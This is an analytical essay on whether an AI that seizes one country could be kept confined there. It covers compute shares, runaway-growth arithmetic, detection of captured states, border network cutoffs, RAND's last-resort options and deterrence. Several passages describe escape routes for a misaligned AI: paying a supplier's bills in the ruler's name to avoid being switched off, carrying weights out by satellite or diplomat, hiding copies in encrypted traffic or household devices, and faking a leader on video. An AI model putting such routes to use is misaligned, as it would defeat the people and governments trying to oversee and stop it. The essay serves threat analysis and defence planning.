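What the interior minister would be buying depends on who made the system and where it runs. The president's country is mid-sized and has its own data centre and a software company that sells abroad. AIs that took over in Washington, Beijing and Pyongyang would have very different means of reaching other countries, and those countries would have different ways to respond. A small autocracy that rents its AI differs again, because the AI would run on machines in another country.

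| | United States | China | North Korea | Small autocracy that rents its AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Very little, as far as anyone knows | Very little at home |
| Home-grown frontier models | The strongest | Some months behind | None known | None |
| Exports others rely on | Software, cloud, AI services, chip design, weapons | Rare earths, magnets, inverters, electronics | Artillery shells, for Russia | Perhaps oil or a mineral |
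| Nuclear warheads | About 3,700 | About 600 | About 50 | None |
| Networks | Open | Filtered, with many links abroad | Almost closed | Usually open |

The warhead figures are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2025 and exclude retired American warheads. The compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to work out where chips went and includes the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have about 18% of the compute.

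The American lead in compute is growing. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but its share of compute is much lower because many of those chips are less powerful.

These figures show where the chips are, but their owners may be in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, so an AI that controlled the American government could put pressure on the owners of many chips outside the United States.

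### Starting with the leader

Forethought argues in its study of AI-enabled coups that very rapid AI progress might make one country dominant over all the others. Whoever seized the country leading in AI, currently the United States and possibly China later, could then end up controlling the rest of the world. In a post announcing the study, Forethought suggested that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to stage a coup in the leading country first.

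A misaligned AI would have the same reason to start with the leader. The study accepts that people might stage a coup with an AI whose real aims they had misjudged, and stay in power only until the AI removed them. If the AI captured the president's country, other people would still hold nearly all the world's compute, whereas an AI that captured the United States would start with most of it, and with the companies whose software updates run on foreign power grids. Other countries would also lose part of their defence, because many of them rent American models to protect their networks.

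The leading country would probably be harder to capture than a dictatorship with a single point of control, where Harari expects a takeover to start. Forethought's April 2025 study argues that AI could make coups possible even in established democracies, but only if it were far more advanced than the systems of that time. Some of the routes the study describes also require the army or the civil service to have automated much of its work.

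### How one country could outgrow the rest

An AI in charge of the leading country might not need to attack other countries to dominate them. In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, one of the main researchers behind the coup study, examines whether a country could do this through economic growth alone. He calls his conclusions speculative and lightly held.

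Today a country that gets richer does not automatically get more workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, it could spend its output on building more of them, and they would produce more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size adds to growth. The curve shoots up to infinity at a finite date, so it can describe only the period before the economy meets physical limits. But a country with a larger Y₀ gets to the steep part sooner.

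Suppose the captured state produces 60 units a year and the rest of the world produces 40. If both grew by 3% a year, the state would still have 60% of the total after a century. Suppose instead that each side's annual growth rate, in per cent, is half its output. In the first year the state grows by 30%, to 78 units, and the rest of the world by 20%, to 48. In the second year the rates rise to 39% and 24%. The state's share rises to 62% after one year, 74% after four, 93% after six and 99% after seven.

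The numbers are invented and hard to believe. In the seventh year, the state's output grows twentyfold. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years for one country to pull so far ahead, and he adds that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

The captured state also has to start with more than half of world output. If it started with the 40 units, it would be the one left behind, provided the other countries traded freely enough to grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is more than the whole, so the comparison has to be with everyone else's output. A ratio of 1 to 3 would become 8 to 3, or about 73% of the total.)

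### What could hold the leader back

Even the United States depends on foreign factories and materials. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) finds that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. A country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so an AI that cared only about its position in ten years might accept the loss. It could also reduce trade gradually while building replacements at home.

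Davidson thinks copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can buy a product and take it apart, hire or bribe someone who understands it, or steal the plans. American companies would also compete to sell their best technology abroad, and the government would have to stop them.

An AI that had captured the country might find this easier than any elected government, because it could order every company to stop selling and wouldn't have to answer to voters who became poorer as a result. Davidson mentions a coup as one way the United States might become determined enough to block copying. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* adds that spies would have nobody to recruit if AIs did all the sensitive work. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a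 head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Both conditions would be hard for the president's country to meet.

The location of the world's factories is harder to overcome. Davidson expects that, by default, American AI systems would tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. The robots would stay in Germany and help it keep up with the United States. But if the AI giving the instructions were misaligned, German industry would be following its plans. The AI could keep its technology to itself and grow more slowly at home, or it could grow faster by becoming essential to factories abroad, which would end its confinement to one country sooner.

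Davidson deliberately leaves out military reaction, which may be the most important limit. Governments that saw their share of world output falling from 40% to 26% in four years would have a strong reason to act before it reached 1%. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may draw the attention of adversaries who want to harm their rivals. But the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Only a small fraction of these could run many copies of a leading model, but an attacker would have to find the right ones and would risk nuclear retaliation. Secret sabotage seems more likely than open war, but it might only slow the AI down.

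If the captured country outgrew the rest of the world, it would be hard to tell whether the takeover was confined as it unfolded. Even if the AI left foreign networks alone, kept its weights inside the country and made no threats, a takeover that looked confined in the loose sense for six years could stop being confined in the seventh. By then other governments might depend on the captured state for almost everything they could not make themselves, and so be unable to refuse its demands.

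### A captured China

An AI that captured China would have plenty of access to other countries, but much less compute than one that captured the United States. Chinese companies maintain inverters, telecom equipment and buses abroad, and the state controls most of the world's rare-earth refining. But the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei is on course to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

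China also gets much of its compute from abroad. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China. China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies as the American economy. Chinese customers can also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI notes is generally allowed under American rules. The shares in the table leave out these rented chips. They would give the AI a presence outside China from the first day, but the chips' owners could cut off its access.

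China's internet filters would do little to protect other countries, because they mainly stop people in China from reaching foreign websites. An AI that ran the filters could let its own traffic out while making it harder for people in China to tell foreigners what had happened.

After a takeover in China, middle confinement would probably fail quickly in countries where a Chinese supplier can update equipment that the power grid needs. Loose confinement would be more likely to hold than after a takeover in the United States, because the United States would still be free and would have most of the world's compute and the strongest models. The United States might not keep that advantage. Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if building superintelligence took a huge industrial effort, because China already has so much of the world's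 manufacturing.

### A ruler who rents

Most countries use advanced AI made in other countries, and there is a case for expecting AI-enabled coups to happen in some of them first. Hardly any of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 took place in mature democracies. Foreign companies have also helped powerful people in poorer countries in ways that would have been harder in the companies' home countries. The United Fruit Company lobbied Washington against Guatemala's government, which was redistributing the company's unused land, and in 1954 the CIA organised a coup there. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

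Safeguards on AI could have a similar gap. When Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over mass surveillance in 2026, it insisted on protection for Americans. A model that refuses to help with a coup in Washington might still help with one abroad if its developer wrote its rules with American law in mind. People who learned how to stage a coup with AI in a small country could then try the same methods in larger ones.

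These arguments are all analogies, and they concern people who misuse AI. They also leave out how much a coup leader needs after the first day. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson discusses a coup in Ghana and points out that the country could function well only if the rest of society cooperated. To replace those people, an AI would need drones, cameras, digital records and reliable electricity, which the poorest countries have the least of. A small oil state with a well-equipped police force would be a more likely place for an AI takeover than a poor country with a long history of coups.

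War could also lead a cautious government to take risks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other wars in which great powers are not fighting each other directly. It cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. A government that is losing ground may deploy an AI before anyone has tested it properly. In a long war, it may also let the AI take over intelligence work and decisions from officials who have fled or died. When several armies and AI systems are acting at once, people may not notice that one system has stopped obeying, or may be unable to tell whose it is.

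Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study, less well grounded than the parts on terrorism and on wars that draw in great powers. They decline to give even rough numbers for the danger, which arises only if smaller states can get AI capable enough to be dangerous. They add that it could shrink if AI helped officials instead of replacing them. Their work on great-power wars is also relevant to the response, because if a captured small state had Russia or China as its patron, the patron could see an American operation to shut down the AI as an attack on its ally.

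### The off switch abroad

Suppose the ruler of a small oil state rents the same kind of system that the president bought, from a company two thousand kilometres away. One day he finds that a prisoner he pardoned is still in jail. His technicians have no local data centre to shut down, but the company can end the service that afternoon, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026 on the American government's orders. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so there is a good chance that the American government could give such an order again.

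The company would have to know that something was wrong, however, and the AI could hide this by continuing to pay the company's bills and answer its emails in the ruler's name. The company might use the same model to look for misuse in its customers' records, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on a model that had taken part in it. Even with good evidence, the company might hesitate to end the service, because that could also stop ambulances and salaries in a country of several million people.

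Delay would give the AI time to move. Suppose the company has a 10% chance each month of discovering the takeover, and the AI needs six months to buy chips and get its weights, or an open-weight substitute, running on machines inside the oil state. It would finish the move undiscovered with probability

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

or about 53%. After that the company could no longer switch it off. The AI would now be inside the border, and the people who lived there would be much worse off for it.

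Before the move, renting also makes confinement harder because the AI has never run inside the country it governs. A takeover by a rented system fails the strict test immediately, because the working copy is abroad. It could still pass the middle test if the company's staff controlled the building and the AI had no power over anything important there. But if the fault is in the model, the company's other customers are using the same faulty model, and the company may be too. The oil state might only be the first place to put the model in charge of the police. Its neighbours could sanction it and guard its borders, but that would not fix the model.

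### A closed country with nuclear weapons

North Korea has few of these connections. No foreign power company knowingly installs North Korean software updates, and sanctions forbid most of the country's exports. China and Russia could cut its main internet links, though radio, satellite connections and people working abroad would remain. Its hackers who steal cryptocurrency and programmers who pose as American staff would be enough to break strict confinement, but none of them controls another country's police or power grid.

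The AI would also be short of chips in North Korea. This makes a takeover there less likely, since an AI able to outwit the security services might need more compute than the country has. The AI could run a smaller open-weight model on smuggled chips, or use stolen money to rent machines abroad, though other countries could shut those machines down.

The same isolation would keep outsiders from finding out. Kim Jong Il, the previous ruler, died on 17 December 2011, and South Korea's intelligence service apparently learned of it two days later, from North Korean television. If the service could miss his death, it could easily miss the moment when his son stopped giving the orders. There would be no independent newspaper to report that officials had disappeared, and very few foreign engineers or customers to report that a system was behaving strangely.

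Once other governments found out, North Korea's nuclear weapons would limit how they could respond. A law North Korea passed in September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Nobody outside the country knows whether it could carry this out. But a government planning to bomb the AI's data centre would have to consider that the AI might also be running the nuclear command system, and that Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border.

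The weapons could also give the AI leverage. North Korea has had them since at least 2006, and South Korea has kept refusing its demands, partly because an attack would bring American retaliation. An AI that wanted only to keep order in North Korea would have as much to lose from that retaliation as Kim does. One with hidden copies abroad and no interest in the country might have much less to lose, so its threats would be more believable, and a neighbour might give in to demands it would have refused from Kim.

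### Where a takeover would be most likely to stay put

Confinement is least plausible, in every sense, if the captured country is the United States. Confinement in the middle sense would fail almost at once, because so many governments and power companies depend on American software and cloud services. Confinement in the loose sense might hold at first, because large countries could probably refuse the AI's demands for a while, though they would suffer badly for it. It would become less likely to hold each year that the AI kept most of the world's compute and grew faster than its opponents.

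In the middle sense, a takeover is most likely to stay inside an isolated state such as North Korea, because hardly anything important abroad depends on the country. But the 26 million people who live there would have little prospect of being freed. In the loose sense, a small autocracy that rents its AI looks safest. It has no nuclear weapons, its exports are usually replaceable, and the supplier can shut the AI down in an afternoon if it acts in time. This depends on the supplier still being under human control.

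A misaligned AI capable of seizing a state is most likely to appear first where the compute and the best models are, which is also where a takeover would be hardest to confine to one country. Small states could still fall first, since a less capable AI could capture them and they can rent a leading model within days. But an AI that started in one would depend on a supplier in the United States or China, and if its goals required more than the small state could provide, the supplier's data centre would be the obvious place to go next.

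## Could other countries shut it in?

To keep the AI inside the president's country, foreign governments would have to notice the takeover, agree on a response, cut the links the AI could use to reach them, and deter it from forcing its way out. Even if they succeeded, the country's thirty million people would still live under the AI, and some of the measures against it would make their lives harder.

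### Telling a captured state from a dictatorship

An AI takeover would send nothing across the border that foreign instruments could detect as easily as fallout from a nuclear accident. On 28 April 1986, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden set off a radiation alarm with his shoes. The contamination came from Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government admitted the accident on television on the evening of the 28th.

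Diplomats in the president's capital would see much the same things as in many dictatorships: a prisoner still in jail after the president had promised to release him, a few technicians missing, and police drones over the main square. The president might stop travelling abroad, but Kim Jong Un also made no known foreign trip in his first six years in power. Diplomats could not rely on television footage of the president either. In 2019, when rumours spread that Turkmenistan's president had died, state television showed him driving in circles beside a burning gas crater. That was reasonable evidence at the time that he was alive, but an AI could now fake such footage.

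A meeting in person would be better evidence, since the president could tell a foreign leader what had happened. He might still keep quiet if the AI controlled the police unit guarding his family, or if he was ashamed of losing his country to the AI.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect an AI beyond human control, using public information and the methods that security companies use to track hackers. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 traces that such an AI might leave. In one of their two threat models, which is close to the president's case, an institution installs an AI for legitimate reasons and the AI exceeds the limits its operators intended. The researchers prioritize this threat model because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have.

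The specialists considered an AI's output the most reliable clue in its behavior. The AI may do far more than a task requires, or apply the skill of a state to a trivial aim. For example, a foreign trade ministry might notice that an official in the president's capital had answered a routine question about tomato tariffs with 90 flawless pages. Bollinger and colleagues rate round-the-clock activity as a much weaker clue because it is easy to mimic.

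The specialists had even more confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. This could expose an AI that had captured a ruler who rents it from one of those companies. But the president's system runs in its own data centre, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see much less of a system that runs locally. Budgets and purchasing records, another of their sources, are useful only where governments publish honest ones. For a closed country, the foreign companies that sell it chips, cooling equipment and spare parts probably have better records.

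They propose an international monitoring network, independent of AI developers and of any single government, which could start with charitable funding. But they say that no one can detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone, and they had no confirmed case to test their methods on.

False alarms would be a serious problem because captured states would be rare. Suppose that one of 50 closed governments has fallen to an AI, and that some sign appears in 90% of captured states and 10% of ordinary ones. On average it would pick out 0.9 captured states and 4.9 ordinary ones, so the chance that a country showing the sign is captured is

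0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.9) ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. A second sign with the same rates would raise this to 62% if the two were independent. They probably would not be, because a government that hides one thing tends to hide others. Few governments would risk a confrontation on odds like these.

Other countries might also find out too late. In a laboratory test, a small model copied itself through four countries in under three hours, whereas the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach after about 12 weeks, more than 700 times as long. The researchers had prepared easy targets for the model, so copying would probably be slower in practice. But even if it took a hundred times longer, the AI could have copies in three other countries before the end of the second week. A quarantine that began in the twelfth week could still limit what the captured state supplied to those copies, but it would be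 too late to confine the AI strictly to one country.

### Persuading other governments

A government that had noticed the takeover would then have to convince others. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, then invaded and found no stockpiles. Claiming that an AI was running an enemy country would be at least as convenient, and the claim would be harder to check. If the president's country were allied with Russia or China, that ally could veto any Security Council sanctions.

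RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president after rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack. They found that they needed to establish who was behind the attack to shape an international response. If an attack came from a state that an AI had captured, other governments would have a more ordinary explanation, that a dictator had ordered it, and those that believed this would negotiate with him.

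Governments may also be wary of helping Washington build the tools for a response. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that other countries reacted to the American order blocking Anthropic's Fable model mainly with concern about a "kill switch" in American hands. The paper suggests that serious cross-border harm could bring countries' interests closer together. Until then, countries have good reason to build AI that Washington cannot switch off. If an AI took over a country that had done so, there would be one fewer way to stop it.

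The most relevant agreement so far is between the United States and China. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks left out chip export controls. Within a week, both governments announced that they had committed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

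The United States and China had announced the channel, but by mid-November there was little sign that anyone could use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency. They have a point, because a channel doesn't help if the other side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

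Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other quickly about serious incidents involving their own models. Such a channel suits an accident in a company's laboratory, but after a takeover in Washington or Beijing, the AI would decide whether to send the warning. The channel would be more useful if the AI had captured a third country. The United States could tell China that it was about to cut off the president's data centre, and why, so that China did not mistake this for the start of a war.

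Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents likely to affect their neighbours. No comparable treaty for AI is in force.

### Three governments that cut their own links

Governments have often restricted the internet at their own borders. On 8 January 2026, as protests spread across Iran, the authorities cut almost all of the country's connection to the outside world. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, measured connectivity at about 1% of its usual level. Access began to return only in the last week of the month. Iran's communications minister said the shutdown cost the economy roughly $35 million a day. Some Iranians still got videos of the protests out through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, though the authorities jammed the signals and having a terminal was a crime.

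China filters continuously instead. Nearly all its foreign traffic passes through a few gateways, where equipment blocks banned addresses and interrupts connections that look suspicious. Many people get past the filters with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a connection's destination, and the state licenses private lines for companies that need them. The system can also act more like a shutdown, as it did on 20 August 2025, when it broke most encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world for about 74 minutes. Nobody outside the government knows whether this was a test or a mistake.

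Russia has had more trouble blocking services. In 2018 its regulator tried to block the messaging service Telegram, which kept moving to new IP addresses at Amazon and Google. The regulator blocked nearly 20 million addresses. This cut off unrelated shops and services, but Telegram kept working, and the regulator gave up in 2020. Russia has since installed filtering equipment across its networks and rehearsed running them separately from the global internet. In a test in December 2024, people in Dagestan and two neighbouring regions lost access to foreign websites and some Russian ones for about a day, and many VPNs failed too.

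In each country the government operated the controls and could exempt itself. Iranian officials and state media stayed online while the government cut off everyone else. An AI that captured such a state could do the same, so other countries would have to block its connections from outside.

### Closing the border from the other side

| Link | Who could cut it from outside | How the AI might get round it |
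|---|---|---|
| Undersea cables and land lines | Neighbours and the countries where the cables land | One neighbour that stays connected |
| Internet routing | Foreign network companies | A network that still carries its traffic |
| Satellite internet | The satellite operator | Another country's satellites |
| Cloud accounts | The cloud company or its government | Accounts in other people's names |
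| Payments | Foreign banks and payment networks | Cryptocurrency or cash |
| Chips | Governments of the countries that make them | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad |

How easily a country's cables can be cut depends heavily on its geography. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke Tonga's only international cable, leaving the main island with only a limited satellite connection for about five weeks. The president's country has land neighbours, and each of them would have to disconnect it.

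Networks route traffic by announcing to one another which addresses they can reach. Foreign networks could cut off the captured state by ignoring its announcements, but this too would require nearly all of them to take part. In March 2022 two large American network companies withdrew from Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia stayed online through others. Ukraine also asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral.

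A small gap would be enough to get a copy out. The one-terabyte model file from the earlier example would take a satellite terminal that uploads 10 megabits a second

(10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds

or about nine days. A diplomat could carry it out faster. Other countries could leave ordinary connections open and look for the file in the traffic, but if thirty million people each sent 10 megabytes a day, the total would be 300 terabytes, and the file would be a third of one per cent of a single day's traffic. Encryption would make it look like everything else. The instructions that the AI sends to copies already abroad would be smaller still.

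Cutting links would therefore do little to keep copies of the AI inside the country. It would do more to limit the AI's other ways of reaching people, because a captured state cannot run a cloud business, push updates to foreign police forces or talk to millions of voters over a satellite terminal. Closing accounts and refusing payments would also make it harder for the copies to rent machines. These measures would cause problems for the countries imposing them. The neighbour that buys a third of its electricity from the president's country would have to find another supplier, and the eleven police forces would lose their software support.

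A complete cut would also help the AI in one respect. Iran's government disconnected its own people from the internet to suppress protests. If other countries cut off the president's country, the exiled journalist's Thursday broadcasts would stop reaching anyone there online, and recorded unrest would probably fall.

### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a more extreme emergency. An AI that threatens a catastrophe has spread around the world or is about to, and the United States has to act quickly and alone. Vermeer examines three options and finds none of them reliable.

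One option is to set off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground and can burn out electronics. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings also weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength, and large computing centres may be among the better-shielded targets. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike.

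At that rate, a country of 300,000 square kilometres would need only about three explosions. They would still probably do more harm to the power grid and hospitals than to a well-built data centre. Vermeer thinks options such as cutting the power to specific targets would probably be better where people can identify them.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States would need control of most of the large companies that carry traffic between networks, and many of those companies are abroad. It might have more success with the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States. Shutting down the root servers would probably make most lookups fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records had expired. But an AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses,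 so the loss would mainly affect people. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points. Blocking the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables might stop most traffic, but probably not all the traffic an AI needed.

The third option is to send other software after the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more promising but highly speculative. A hunter/killer might need as much independence as the AI it was chasing, and people could lose control of it too. Its one advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

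That advantage would be large if the AI had captured a mid-sized country and everyone else still held nearly all the world's compute, but it would disappear if the captured country were the United States. The AI would then have most of the compute, the nine root-server organisations and the nuclear weapons, so Vermeer's options would be available mainly to the AI.

### Threatening to sabotage the project

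If shutting the AI in by force is so difficult, foreign governments might try threats. The best-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), concerns the period before anyone has lost control. It argues that any country racing to build AI far better than people at nearly everything would endanger its rivals, because the country could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and the AI might threaten everyone if it didn't. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and a government that expected this would not start.

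They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threatened attacks escalate. Spies first read the developers' messages, then secretly damage training so that the model turns out worse than expected. Rivals next launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, then fire missiles, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the arrangement already exists by default because data centres are hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could attack in the meantime.

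Critics doubt that threatening sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. In 2025 the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison, and Jason Ross Arnold argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers that the proposal has an observability problem. Everyone can see a nuclear attack, and retaliation comes afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, so a government would have to guess how far a rival had progressed. If it guessed wrong, it could act too late to prevent the system from being built or attack a foreign company whose AI wasn't dangerous. The attack might also only delay the project if its code and weights are stored elsewhere.

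As partial answers, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. These measures would probably reduce mistakes between the United States and China. They would have done nothing about the president, who bought a finished product to run his police. No foreign intelligence service would have seen that purchase as a bid to dominate the world.

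### Would an AI respond to a threat?

After a takeover, a threat to retaliate only if attacked would have to deter the AI itself. Nuclear deterrence between states assumes that the threatened party understands and believes the threat, has something to lose that the other side can reach, and is able to hold back from attacking. It also assumes that this party expects its enemies to find out who attacked them, and to spare it if it doesn't attack.

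*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that even force might not sway a powerful AI outside human control. If the AI could copy itself and secure its own computers and energy, the paper argues, it would be unlikely to share the incentives that make people give way. The paper also raises the concern that AI could make attacks much harder to trace.

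This seems too pessimistic about an AI that rules one country. A capable AI would surely understand a threat, and it might weigh consequences more consistently than a frightened general. The president's system also runs at a known location and has an aim that bombing would badly disrupt, so it has more to lose than an agent that runs on stolen computers.

Whether it had enough to lose would depend on its copies. Let G be what the AI would gain by attacking abroad, L what it would lose if other countries retaliated, and q the chance it gives to their doing so. Leaving aside the risks it faces at home, the AI holds back if

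G < q × L

Suppose an AI would gain 20 by attacking other countries, would lose 100 if retaliation destroyed everything it values, and thinks retaliation is 50% likely. Its expected loss is 50, which is more than the gain, so it doesn't attack. If hidden copies abroad could save 70% of what it values, retaliation would destroy only 30, the expected loss would fall to 15, and it would attack. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an AI would be easiest to deter in the first days after a takeover, before it had copies elsewhere, which is also when other governments would be least likely to know about the takeover.

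Foreign governments might also threaten something the AI doesn't value. Threats against a dictator usually target his life, his palace or his hold on power. If foreign governments believed the president was still in charge and threatened to kill him, the AI would risk losing only someone who appears on television, and it could replace him with generated video. They could threaten the whole country instead, but foreign voters would care about its thirty million people, while the AI might care only about those people's police records, so it could reasonably expect the governments to back down first.

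Deterrence looks most useful against an AI that attacks openly, has few copies abroad, and has no aims beyond its own border. It would do much less to stop an AI from slowly building up hidden footholds, each hard to trace and too small to justify a war.

### What has to be ready beforehand

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) describes what governments might do once an AI is beyond control and regaining control would be extremely difficult. He distinguishes accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, from cases where an AI actively resists. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. For an AI that resists, he recommends that people deliberately impose increasingly severe measures and keep them in place until they have confirmed that the danger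 is over.

The steps fall into three classes. The mildest involve close monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre. The second class includes cutting networks and denying the AI compute, with several countries acting together. The most severe would shut down power and industry, causing catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher points out that the middle class in his framework works only if the authorities can reach the infrastructure the AI depends on. In a captured state they could not, because the AI would have replaced them. Foreign governments could cut each link from outside the country, but they would have to violate its sovereignty to switch off the data centre. His framework leaves out detection and international politics, which are the hardest parts of containing a takeover of one country. The unfinished communication line between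 Washington and Beijing does not fill that gap.

After the takeover, governments could still freeze payments, refuse to sell chips and close any cloud accounts they managed to trace. Other measures would be of little use unless they were already in place.

Locating chips is one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues propose software in AI chips that works out roughly where they are from how long signals take to travel. Nothing moves faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds can be at most

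300,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 300 km

away. It could delay its answer to seem further off, but it could not seem nearer. A smuggled chip that failed the check could disable itself. Makers could add the software to existing chips through an update, but an AI that already held the chips could refuse to install it. The software would therefore have to be on the chips before they reached the captured state, and it would not stop chips that the president had bought legally.

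Companies also need a way to stop their own models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed American law, would require leading developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Such a switch could stop an AI that an American company hosted for a foreign ruler, but not copies already running elsewhere.

Preparation at home may matter most. A country that has rehearsed running its power stations by hand and has a second supplier for its police software can cut its links to the captured state without wrecking itself. Gruetzemacher argues that such resilience also makes leaders more willing to order drastic measures because they know the harm will be bearable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, a RAND study by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), similarly puts resilience and avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI.

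Some defences work however clever the attacker is. An AI cannot send a signal through a cable that does not exist, or forge a correctly protected digital signature without the key. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay drawing on another, more hopeful RAND paper, argues that such protections would also help against AI-armed dictators. That makes them easier to justify to a parliament that thinks a takeover is far-fetched. But installing them across a country's water pumps, substations and hospitals would take years, so it could not be done in the weeks after a takeover.

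Any quarantine would also have to last. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might split its weights among thousands of household devices and leave a small program running to read the news. When the program found reports that governments were relaxing their controls, it would reassemble the weights and restart the AI. An AI that had captured a state would not need to do this, since its data centre would still be running behind the blockade.

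Suppose ten countries have to keep their links closed, and each has a 3% chance every year of giving up, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are still holding out after five years is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. A treaty that punished the first country to leave would improve the odds. The AI would presumably try to worsen them, starting with the neighbour that used to buy its electricity and has just had a cold winter.
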